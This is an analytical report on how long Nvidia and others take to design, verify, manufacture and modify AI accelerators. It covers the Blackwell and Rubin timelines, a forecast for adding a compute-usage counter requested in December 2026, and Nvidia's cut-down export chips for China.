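# Lead times in designing and redesigning AI chips, and how they limit fast policy responses

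## How an AI chip is designed, tested and made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. A leading model needs many thousands of these chips, and only a handful of companies can design or make them, so governments that want some control over AI have begun to look at the hardware. Some lawmakers and researchers want chips to include functions that would help enforce rules, such as a way to confirm which country a chip is in after it is sold. How soon such a function could reach customers depends on its lead time, which is the time from deciding on a change to shipping products that include it.

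If a government asked in December 2026 for a new function in AI chips, manufacturers might ship it within a year, provided that it fits into firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip or its board and that the manufacturer can update. If the function needs new circuitry, a fair guess is about three years, or late 2029.

Outsiders can only guess how long Nvidia takes to design a chip, because it does not publish its engineering timelines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a set of designs for building rule enforcement into AI hardware, cites unnamed sources for an estimate of three years from design to rollout of a major architectural change. Futurum's analyst note *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, as fast for a top accelerator, although OpenAI and Broadcom took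 nine months for Jalapeño. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* gives 3 to 4 years and more than 100 engineers as typical, compared with 18 months and about 30 engineers at the chip company Neuchips. Synopsys supplied Neuchips with design software, so it had a reason to make the typical figure look long.

C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC (2026), told investors that it takes two to three years of preparation before a customer can design a product on an advanced process, then another one to two years to ramp up production. Wei was explaining why Intel would not catch up soon. His figures apply better to a customer moving to an unfamiliar factory than to Nvidia, which has used TSMC for years.

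Following one function through design, testing and manufacture shows where the time goes. The example here is a counter that records how much computing a chip has done and that the chip's owner cannot reset.

### Architecture and code

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen steps, many of which overlap. The work begins with a plan that sets the chip's purpose, required speed, maximum power draw and maximum cost. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each block an area, some memory and a share of the wiring between blocks. Adding the counter at this point takes almost no work, because it is just one more small block on a diagram. Companies rarely say how long planning and architecture take by themselves, and the totals above include both.

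By the end of this stage the company has largely settled the area budget and the manufacturing process. The process is hard to change later, because every factory has its own design rules and its own library of ready-made circuit elements. The World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022) estimates that moving a product to another plant takes about six months and switching to another manufacturer takes a year or more, since engineers must alter the design to suit the new process. Manufacturers also release their design rules in stages. Intel's customers had an early version of the design kit for its 18A process in September 2022. Intel released the production version in July 2024 and launched its own first processors on 18A in January 2026, 40 months after the early kit and 18 months after the production version.

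Next, engineers write the circuit as code, called RTL, that specifies what every register and data path does at each tick of the chip's clock. Wong and colleagues report that only about 20–30% of this code is new in most modern designs; the rest is blocks that the company licenses or has used before. If someone already sells a suitable counter or cryptographic block, writing the code may be quick, but fitting the block into the chip and testing it there will still be slow.

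The stage ends with the RTL freeze, when the team locks the code. This happens once the tests have met the team's coverage targets and no serious bugs remain open. After the freeze, the team accepts only corrections, and each needs a formal change order, new tests and a proof that the altered circuit still matches the code. A change that a government requests the week after the freeze will in practice have to wait for the next chip.

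### Why verification takes so much of the effort

Verification means checking that a design does what it should before manufacturing. Wong and colleagues estimate that it takes up to 70% of total project effort. Transistors can't be changed once the chip is made, so the team tries to find every error beforehand, even though the chip has more possible states than any computer could test.

Engineers check a design through simulation and formal verification. In simulation, they define which inputs are legal, let software generate millions of random combinations within those limits, and compare the results with a reference model. One full run on a complex chip, with tens of thousands of test cases, can take thousands of processor-hours. In formal verification, software either proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. That would suit a rule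 such as "no command from the owner resets the counter". But proof software struggles with large blocks that have wide data paths, so teams prove the critical properties of small blocks and simulate everything else. The first 90% of test cases go quickly, but the rest can require weeks of hand-written tests. SemiWiki, covering an earlier industry survey, reported that processor projects had about five verification engineers for every designer, and that debugging took up 47% of verification time.

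Testing each block separately is not enough either. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which each block is correct, the proofs pass and the software starts up in emulation, but the product still fails because of how hardware, firmware and workload interact. Most of the counter's problems would come from such interactions. It may count correctly but lose its total when the chip enters a low-power state or when firmware crashes at the wrong moment, and an owner who wants to cheat will look for such cases.

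The best public evidence on how often this work succeeds comes from a survey that Siemens, a maker of chip-design software, runs with Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* drew on 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* gives results for the participants working on conventional chips, 5% of whom reported first silicon good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The latest exact figure for late projects is from 2024, when 75% ran behind schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the share of late projects in earlier years at about two-thirds and the first-time success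 rate at around 30%.

The 5% figure is uncertain because it represents only about 16 of 320 people. The long decline from 30% is also less reliable than it looks. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the organizers stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists in 2024 and switched to a commercial sample provider. The 2024 and 2026 editions do use the same method and have samples of similar size (Clarke, in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, counted 597 respondents for 2024). Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the results, warns against blaming any single cause.

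Experienced companies may do better than the average. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports the sharpest decline in first-silicon success among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, including cloud companies. Still, a large share of the 2026 sample worked on processors and AI accelerators, and some large chipmakers plan for as many as four corrected versions. A realistic schedule therefore includes time for at least one corrected version.

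### Layout, tape-out and the price of a late change

Once the code is frozen, software translates it into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. Engineers repeat this many times, because moving one block to shorten a wire may crowd another. Meanwhile, firmware teams run the design on emulators, which are large arrays of reconfigurable chips that imitate the future product at a small fraction of its speed. This lets them have most of the firmware ready before the first real chip arrives.

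Layout ends with sign-off, a final round of checks that every signal arrives on time, power reaches every part of the chip, and the drawing follows the factory's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. The drawing then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory turns it into masks, patterned plates that each print one layer of the chip. Published schedules usually include layout in the time before tape-out and mask making in the wait for first silicon, rather than listing them separately.

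Each stage builds on the output of the one before, so a late change takes much more work than an early one. During architecture, adding the counter means redrawing a diagram. While the code is still open, it means writing a block and testing it. After the freeze, the team must reopen the code, repeat part of the verification, and redo the layout and the sign-off. Designers scatter spare gates across a chip so that they can repair a small logic error by rewiring them, which requires new masks for only a few metal layers, but a few spare gates are not enough to build a tamper-resistant counter.

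After tape-out, changing the circuit requires a respin, which is a corrected version of the chip made with new masks and another pass through the factory. Wong and colleagues distinguish a minor respin, which alters some of the metal wiring, from a major one, which repeats the whole flow and usually needs a full mask set. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, but they say the delay can cost more, with even three months costing billions when demand is this high. Companies still do respins when they have to. In 2024, Nvidia changed a mask to raise the yield of its Blackwell chips.

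Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, discussing the 2024 survey in Semiconductor Engineering, attributed 70% of respins to design errors that followed from changes in the specification. A new legal requirement introduced mid-project is such a change, so it could lead to a respin.

### Wafers, packaging and first shipments

Sources disagree somewhat on how long the factory takes. In *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written during the 2021 chip shortage, Yinug gave an average of 12 weeks for a finished wafer, the silicon disc that carries many chips, and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes. Production can involve up to 1,400 steps. Wong and colleagues give 3 to 4 months for wafers, but only 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first silicon, and several weeks less if the company pays for priority. The longer figures seem safer for a large AI chip on a new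 process.

The wafer is then cut into pieces, which go to packaging. TSMC uses a technique called CoWoS to join an AI chip's logic and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that models chip production, estimates that factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and begin packaging about 8 weeks before. The memory must be available before packaging begins, and it must pass its own qualification. In January 2026, the market-research firm TrendForce (2026) reported that suppliers were still adjusting HBM4, the newest generation, to qualify for Nvidia's next chips.

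Shortages of manufacturing capacity can lengthen all these times. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, so packaging and memory were the constraints. By January 2026, the large cloud companies were telling TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. A company that delays its chip to add a function may therefore lose its place in the production queue and wait longer than the engineering requires.

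When the first chips come back, engineers power them up, look for faults and work around what they can in firmware. How long this takes depends on what they find; Wong and colleagues describe design teams under pressure to cut validation from years to months. Qualification follows, and includes a burn-in, in which chips typically run hot for 72 to 168 hours to expose weak parts, and tests in complete systems with the drivers and operating software that customers will use. Once a version passes, the company freezes it as the production version and raises output. Yinug allows around 24 weeks to raise a new chip's yield and volume, and up to 26 weeks from a customer's order to delivery.

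These stages add up to roughly the three-year estimate. A fast design takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out. First silicon takes another two to four months, and a production order takes up to six more if the company waits for test results before placing it. Together these take 26 to 34 months, not counting testing or a respin, and a few months for each brings the total to about three years. With Synopsys' typical design time, the total would be four or five years. A company that already has a chip at the architecture stage can add the counter to it instead of starting a new one, which saves the time already spent on that chip.

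### Four places where a function can live

All of this applies to new circuitry, which many functions don't need. A designer can implement a function in the chip's circuitry, in fuses, in firmware, or outside the chip in software or on an added board.

| Place | Who can change it | Does it work on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The chip's designer, with new masks | No |
| Fuses | The manufacturer, normally before sale | Rarely: only if it left spare fuses and a way to set them |
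| Firmware | Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key | Yes, if the owner installs the update |
| Software or added boards | The manufacturer, the server maker, a cloud company or the owner | Yes, though the owner can often remove it |

Fuses are tiny on-chip switches that the manufacturer sets permanently after the wafer is finished. Companies routinely use them to disable a few defective cores and sell the chip as a slower model, and almost no Nvidia GPU leaves the factory with every core active. Setting a fuse needs no new mask, so it is by far the quickest way to change what a physical chip can do. But a fuse can only disable or select features the designers already included, so it could not add a counter to a chip designed without one.

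Fuses can also store keys, and two basic security functions depend on this. One is secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware signed by its manufacturer. In a common arrangement, the factory burns a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key into fuses. When the chip powers on, a small unchangeable program in the circuit uses that key to check the firmware's signature, and halts if the check fails. Without secure boot, an owner could replace firmware that enforces a rule with firmware that doesn't.

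Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the code it is running. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its loaded code, then signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key that no other chip has. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. Because the proof depends on the key staying secret, the key and the circuit that protects it must be in place when the chip leaves the factory, and a later update can't supply them with the same assurance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that many such components are already common in ordinary computing, but that researchers have not yet worked out how to adapt them to AI governance and protect them against tampering.

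If a chip has these foundations, changing its firmware is faster than redesigning it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes that chips should stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence from a regulator, so that a smuggled chip would soon be useless. The paper's rough estimate is 3 months to develop a proof of concept and 6 months for a sturdier version, though it notes that the true time depends on details of the chips that are not public. These estimates cover only development. The manufacturer would still have to test the update on every model it supports, and owners would have to install it, which owners of smuggled chips would have a strong reason to avoid.

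Software and added boards require the least work from the chip's designer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests replacing a server's network card or its management controller, the small separate processor that supervises the machine, with a version that enforces rules, or adding an external device that measures the AI chip's power use. This shortens the time to deployment and could reach chips in countries that are not allowed to buy the newest ones. However, an attacker can separate an added part from the AI chip more easily than a built-in one, so the paper considers a tamper-resistant enclosure around both.

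*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that accelerators without any attestation will stay in service for a substantial transition period, even if every new model has it. The paper argues that this is tolerable because a rule covering all new chips will apply to a growing share of total computing power as old chips are replaced. That holds for the average owner, but someone set on evading the rule would keep the old chips for as long as they worked.

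## The calendar of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips

Blackwell and Rubin are Nvidia's two latest architectures, the basic designs that families of chips share. A new architecture is the natural time to add a function that needs new circuitry. Nvidia has never said when it began to design either one, but most of the later dates are public because investors ask about the next chip every three months. Those dates are enough to estimate the second half of the lead time fairly well and to put some limits on the first half.

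Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its quarters don't match the calendar. When the company promised in August 2024 to ramp up Blackwell production in the fourth quarter, it meant the three months to late January 2025.

### Blackwell and the 2024 mask change

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. On an earnings call that May, chief executive Jensen Huang said the chips would start shipping in the quarter ending in July and that volumes would rise the following quarter, according to Quartz. In early August the press reported a delay. CRN's *Nvidia: Blackwell GPU Production Expected To Ramp Up In Q4* mentions reports that it would last three months or more, and Fortune (2024) cites a report of a design flaw from the technology news site The Information.

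Nvidia gave its own account on August 28. Colette Kress, the finance chief, wrote, "We executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kress added that Nvidia had shipped samples to customers in the quarter to July, and that between November and January production would ramp up and Blackwell would bring in several billion dollars. Huang told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes. According to Fierce Sensors, he also said that customers already had working samples in several system configurations.

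So the chip worked, but too few of those made were usable. In October 2024, at the launch of a supercomputer in Denmark, Huang admitted that the flaw was in Nvidia's design and was not TSMC's fault. Nvidia has said little about the physical cause, and the most detailed account at the time came from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. A Blackwell GPU consists of two large dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. According to SemiAnalysis, the dies, the bridges between them and the base underneath expanded by different amounts as they heated up, which warped the package. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia had to redesign the top metal layers of the die and the bumps that connect it to the base. That would fit a change that raises yield without altering what the chip does, but Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

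Nvidia changed a mask for Blackwell, and the production ramp came a quarter later than Huang had forecast in May. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*, counts Blackwell among the chips whose supposed flaws turned out to be rumors once production began, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own statements.

That makes the delay about three months. It is closer to six if measured from the quarter to July, when Huang had promised the first production shipments, unless the samples count as shipments. The engineers may have redrawn the masks quickly. Outsiders don't know when they found the fault, but the press heard of it in early August, and by August 28 Kress was describing the mask change in the past tense. Most of the remaining time probably went into making wafers with the new masks and packaging them.

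Nvidia did not publish the cost of the fix. Its gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter to July 2024, which it attributed partly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and partly to a larger share of new products. The whole fall was worth about $1 billion on revenue of $30 billion, so that quarter's write-downs probably cost less than that. The postponed sales were much larger, since Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products between November and January and a quarter's delay pushed back revenue on roughly that scale. Nvidia may have permanently lost little of this revenue, because demand for Blackwell was well above supply and customers kept buying the older Hopper chips in the meantime.

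Three months is probably close to the minimum for a circuit change after tape-out, because Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to hurry and did not change what the chip does. Keeping the function the same may have saved more time than hurrying did. The corrected chips would behave like the samples, so customers could keep testing their software and servers on the samples while the factory made new wafers. Adding the usage counter would change what the chip does, so Nvidia would have to verify the design again and customers would have to repeat some of their tests.

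### Rubin from its first mention to its first shipments

Nvidia first named Rubin in June 2024, when it extended its public roadmap to 2027, as The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* recounts. It gave more detail at its annual GTC conference on March 18, 2025, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Charts AI Data Center Roadmap Through 2028* (2025). Rubin was to follow in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027, and another architecture, Feynman, in 2028.

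The financial analyst Dan Nystedt forecast a tape-out in June 2025 and samples in September at the earliest, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*. Nvidia said nothing definite until August 2025, when Huang visited TSMC. He said that Nvidia had taped out six new chips and that all of them were in TSMC's factories, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Rubin GPU is the company's 'most advanced' AI architecture*. The six were the Rubin GPU, the Vera CPU that accompanies it, and four networking chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reports that Kress confirmed on the next earnings call that the chips were "in fab". The tape-out therefore probably fell between June and August 2025.

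TrendForce relayed reports from Taiwan that put Rubin's trial production in October 2025, its final design by March 2026, and mass production from the second quarter of 2026. If those reports were right, Nvidia had about five months between the trial run and the final design, which is enough for a round of corrections. Nvidia has not said whether Rubin needed one.

Wccftech reported that the first Rubin GPUs had reached Nvidia's labs by about the start of November 2025. In January 2026, Huang announced that all six chips were back from the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). Customers received their first samples in February. Sending samples usually means that the company has fixed the main performance and power targets, as Williams explains in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*. Volume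 shipments began in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints Nvidia's list of cloud companies that by then had the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, running.

| Milestone | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Start of design | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia names or announces it | March 2024 (formal announcement) | June 2024 (name only) |
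| Tape-out | Not public | June to August 2025 |
| First GPUs in Nvidia's labs | Not public | By about November 2025 |
| Samples to customers | May to July 2024 | February 2026 |
| Volume shipments | November 2024 to January 2025 | August to October 2026 |

Rubin thus took 12 to 16 months from tape-out to volume shipment. The factory steps account for perhaps 8 to 10 of those months. Nvidia and its customers needed the rest for testing and for getting the racks and the other five chips to work together. Both generations took about six months to go from samples to volume, although only Blackwell had a publicly known mask change in between. Nvidia seems to have set a more cautious schedule for Rubin than the tight one Huang gave for Blackwell in May 2024.

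Announcements of "production" are an unreliable way to date a chip's progress. Huang said in January 2026 that Rubin was in production, and at GTC in March that it was in full production. Later in the year, Nvidia issued a press release about full production, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* added "again" to its headline. If a law had tied a deadline to the start of production, Nvidia and the regulator could have disagreed about the date by more than half a year.

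A new generation of chips doesn't immediately make up most of Nvidia's sales. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports a record debut for Vera Rubin, but its $20 billion in revenue was less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-center business took in that quarter. A function introduced with Rubin would have been missing from most of what Nvidia sold in the first months after launch.

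### Where the three-year figure comes from

The Rubin calendar allows a rough check on the three-year estimate for a major architectural change, which rests on unnamed sources.

Nvidia named Rubin in June 2024 and shipped it in volume 26 to 28 months later. The true lead time is longer, because Nvidia must have begun planning the chip before giving it a name and a year. Futurum estimates 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, and Rubin took another 12 to 16 months after tape-out. Together these give a lead time of 30 to 40 months, or about three years, with a start between mid-2023 and early 2024. However, Futurum's estimate is an analyst's general figure and isn't based on anything known about Rubin.

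Nvidia's roadmaps offer weaker support. In June 2024 the company showed its plans up to 2027, and in March 2025 up to 2028, about three years ahead each time. This may be because engineers start on a generation around the time the company first mentions it, or it may reflect what customers need to know to plan data centers. In March 2026 Nvidia added details for 2026 to 2028 but announced nothing for 2029, which doesn't mean that it had stopped designing chips.

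Nvidia plans to release its Rosa CPU in 2028, two years after Vera, but Rosa could still take four years to develop. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) infers that the company has cut its CPU development cycle from four years to two, probably by adding a design team. Two teams on staggered schedules could release a CPU every two years while each spent four years on its own chip.

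Three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long Nvidia takes to develop a new architecture, with perhaps six months of uncertainty either way. A start date from Nvidia could still show that it is wrong.

### How Nvidia can release a chip every year

Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's pattern as a new architecture every couple of years, with an update in the years between: Blackwell, then Blackwell Ultra, then Rubin, with Rubin Ultra and Feynman to come. Huang overstated this pace when he ended the roadmap part of the March 2026 keynote with "Every single year, brand new architecture", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Still, Nvidia can only release a new architecture or an update every year if it works on several generations at once.

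Nvidia has not explained publicly how it divides its engineers, but the keynote shows that work on its chip generations overlaps. In March 2026 Nvidia was producing racks of Blackwell Ultra while customers tested samples of Rubin. Huang said that Rubin Ultra was taping out, and he named the CPU and networking chips that would accompany Feynman. If Rubin's design began by early 2024, as the estimate above suggests, engineers were working on it before Nvidia announced Blackwell. Architects do most of their work early, so they can move on to the next chip while others verify the current one, lay it out and bring it up in the lab.

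A yearly release shortens the wait for the next product, but it shortens the wait for a new function much less. Suppose a chip takes 36 months from the first plan to shipment, and the team accepts new functions only during the first 12. The shortest possible wait would then be 24 months, for a function requested just before the design closes to new functions.

If the company starts a new design every 24 months, a request may arrive just after the current design has closed to new requests. It then waits 12 months for the next design to start and another 36 for that chip to ship, a total of 48 months. The average wait across all possible arrival dates is 36 months. If the company starts a design every 12 months, one is always open, and the wait is between 24 and 36 months, with an average of 30. Doubling the number of releases therefore cuts the average wait by only six months. Even if Nvidia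 started a new chip every month, no request could reach customers in less than 24 months.

Nvidia's position is somewhere between the two cases, because an intermediate chip such as Rubin Ultra probably reuses much of the previous design. Engineers might be able to add a small separate block to such a chip, but a change to how the processor cores handle data would have to wait for a new architecture.

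### A silicon change requested in December 2026

Suppose a government asks Nvidia in December 2026 to build the usage counter into the circuitry of its AI chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the dates when it finalizes its designs, so we have to use the Rubin calendar and the current roadmap to infer which chip could include the counter.

It is too late to add a counter to the first version of Rubin, because its design went to the factory in mid-2025 and the chips are in customers' data centers. Nvidia could make a revised version with a counter, but this would be a far larger change than the one that delayed Blackwell.

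Rubin Ultra is almost certainly closed too, although its current state is disputed. In March 2026, Nvidia planned to launch it in 2027 with four compute dies per package and a new rack, Kyber, that holds 144 packages. In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Nvidia had gone back to two dies because it doubted that it could manufacture the larger package reliably. A week later, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited SemiAnalysis on problems with the circuit board in the middle of the rack. Nvidia disputed the SemiAnalysis report and said that its roadmap was intact. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that Huang did not mention the reported rack delay when he made that promise in mid-July. Kress, who has been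 interim chief executive since Huang resigned in November 2026, repeated in Nvidia's latest results that the roadmap was on track.

Who is right matters little for the counter. Changing the number of dies in a package doesn't require a new circuit on each die, and a delay to the rack doesn't change the chip. A long delay would give Nvidia time for a respin, but Nvidia would have to risk a finished design to add a counter no customer had asked for.

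Nvidia has two chips due in 2028. It announced one of them, Rubin HPC, for scientific computing, only in November 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports that this chip has more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with over 28,000 in Rubin (*At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). Kampman (2026) infers from this that it has four dies (*Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*). Since Nvidia is already advertising a core count and a list of features, it has presumably settled the architecture, and it is probably too late to change it.

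The deadline for adding a new function to Feynman is probably earlier than usual, although Nvidia calls it the next major architecture and such a chip would normally be the best place for one. Feynman will be the first Nvidia GPU with stacked dies, and Jon Peddie Research expects TSMC to make it on A16, a process new to Nvidia. Because of both changes, the designers have to agree with TSMC and the memory makers on how the parts fit together long before tape-out.

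Nvidia has announced no successor to Feynman. According to The Next Platform, a Feynman Ultra is likely, and the yearly pattern would put it in 2029 and another new architecture in 2030. At least one later design appears to be open to outside influence, because Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was working with Anthropic to optimize future architectures for Anthropic's models.

The dates in the table are based on each chip shipping in September of its year and taping out 13 months earlier, roughly as Rubin did. The largest unknown is how long before tape-out the team stops accepting new functions. Twelve months seems a sensible central guess, but the table also gives the last date for a request if the team stops 18 or 6 months before tape-out.

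| Chip | Assumed tape-out | Closes 18 months before | Closes 12 months before | Closes 6 months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman (2028) | August 2027 | February 2026 | August 2026 | February 2027 |
| Possible Feynman Ultra (2029) | August 2028 | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Possible new architecture (2030) | August 2029 | February 2028 | August 2028 | February 2029 |

If the central guess is right, the request comes four months too late for Feynman. It goes instead into the 2029 chip, whose design can still be changed for another eight months. Customers receive the counter in September 2029, 33 months after the request.

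If designs stay open until six months before tape-out, Feynman could still include the counter, and the wait would fall to 21 months. But the engineers would have only until February 2027 to specify the counter, write or license the code, and find space for it on the chip. That might be enough time for a block that someone has already designed and tested, but hardly for anything new. If designs close 18 months before tape-out, engineers would face the same February 2027 deadline for the 2029 chip. The counter would then probably not arrive until 2030, after a wait of 45 months.

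The result also depends on when Feynman ships. If it ships in December 2028 instead of September, every date in its row is three months later, and the request misses the chip by only one month on the central guess. If it ships in March 2028, its design closes before the request in all three cases. The 2029 chip is also uncertain, because Nvidia might build it from unchanged Feynman dies. There would then be no new circuit to put the counter in, and the wait would again run to 2030.

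There may be a one-in-five chance that Nvidia could still add a simple counter to Feynman without delaying it, and a somewhat better than even chance that it could do so for the 2029 chip. Nvidia could also reopen Feynman's design after it has closed and launch the chip later. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, so a three-month delay might postpone at least that much in sales, and Nvidia would be unlikely to do this unless a law forced it to.

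The estimate for 2029 also assumes that Nvidia has a finished specification in December 2026. If the government and the company first spend eight months negotiating what the counter must record and who may read it, the specification will not be ready until August 2027. The central guess is that by then it will be too late to add the counter to the 2029 chip as well.

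## Chips cut down to meet export rules

In August 2022, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a slower version that didn't need a licence. A stricter rule blocked that version in October 2023, and Nvidia had samples of a replacement about three weeks later. Nvidia only removed capability from chips it already made, so it avoided the roughly three years that new circuitry takes.

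### The A800 and the H800

The government first imposed the restriction by letter, telling Nvidia on August 26, 2022 that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China. The company filing in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* shows that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equaled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported.

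The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the public rule six weeks later, on October 7. The limits for chips took effect on October 21, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A chip needed a licence if it had both a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips and a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS (2022) wrote that it would review most applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial.

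The A100 reached both limits. Its links carried 600 gigabytes per second, and its peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gave it a score of 4,992. Nvidia only had to get below one of the limits, and it chose to reduce the link speed. On November 7, it confirmed that it was offering a new chip, the A800, in China. In *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, Lee (2022) compared a distributor's specifications for the A800 with those of the A100 and found that the A800's link speed was 400 gigabytes per second.

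That was ten weeks after the letter and one month after the public rule. Production had started earlier, as Nvidia's spokesperson said that the A800 "went into production in Q3". This was within nine weeks of the letter if the spokesperson meant Nvidia's financial quarter, and within five if they meant the calendar quarter. Customers may have received chips almost as quickly. The *NVDA 3Q23 transcript* records Nvidia telling investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the revenue it lost that quarter. But the spokesperson had called the A800 "another" alternative, so some of those sales were probably of lesser chips that Nvidia already had.

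The H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, followed in March 2023. Nvidia had less reason to hurry with it, because it had only begun shipping the H100 in the quarter to October 2022, as Jon Peddie Research noted. Slowing the links was also the only way to comply without a large loss of computing performance. The H100's computing score is nearly 16,000, so Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's performance by about 70% to get below 4,800.

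Analysts disagreed about how much the slower links mattered. Wayne Lam of CCS Insight told Reuters that they were a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. *Wafer Wars*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Xie et al., 2023), described performance in actual AI work as nearly identical and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China. BIS came closer to the second view in 2023, when it explained that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

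### How Nvidia made the cut

Nvidia and its distributors have published what changed in the A800, but how Nvidia changed it mostly has to be inferred. The spokesperson said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. This suggests that Nvidia used fuses or another permanent setting, since a customer might reverse an ordinary software option. Lam called the A800 a repackaged A100. The A800's speed of 400 gigabytes per second is consistent with that, because an A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and switching off four would leave exactly 400. An H100 has 18 such links, and the H800's speed also matches eight of them.

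The timing is better evidence that Nvidia didn't redesign the circuit. Nvidia had the A800 in production within nine weeks, less time than it usually takes to make new wafers. Unless Nvidia knew about the limits well before the letter, it must have used dies that the factory had already finished or nearly finished.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

BIS replaced its test on October 17, 2023, and dropped link speed as a criterion. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter. The A800 and H800 had kept enough computing power to be covered by the new test. In a filing, Nvidia listed both among the products that now needed a licence, along with several weaker chips and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

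The rule itself, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defines two quantities:

- Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimeters

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically do per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest result counts. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

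BIS added the density measure because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the limit, into an equally powerful system. For data-center chips, the two quantities give four ways to fall under the rule:

| Level of control | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
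| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

At the lighter level, an exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence.

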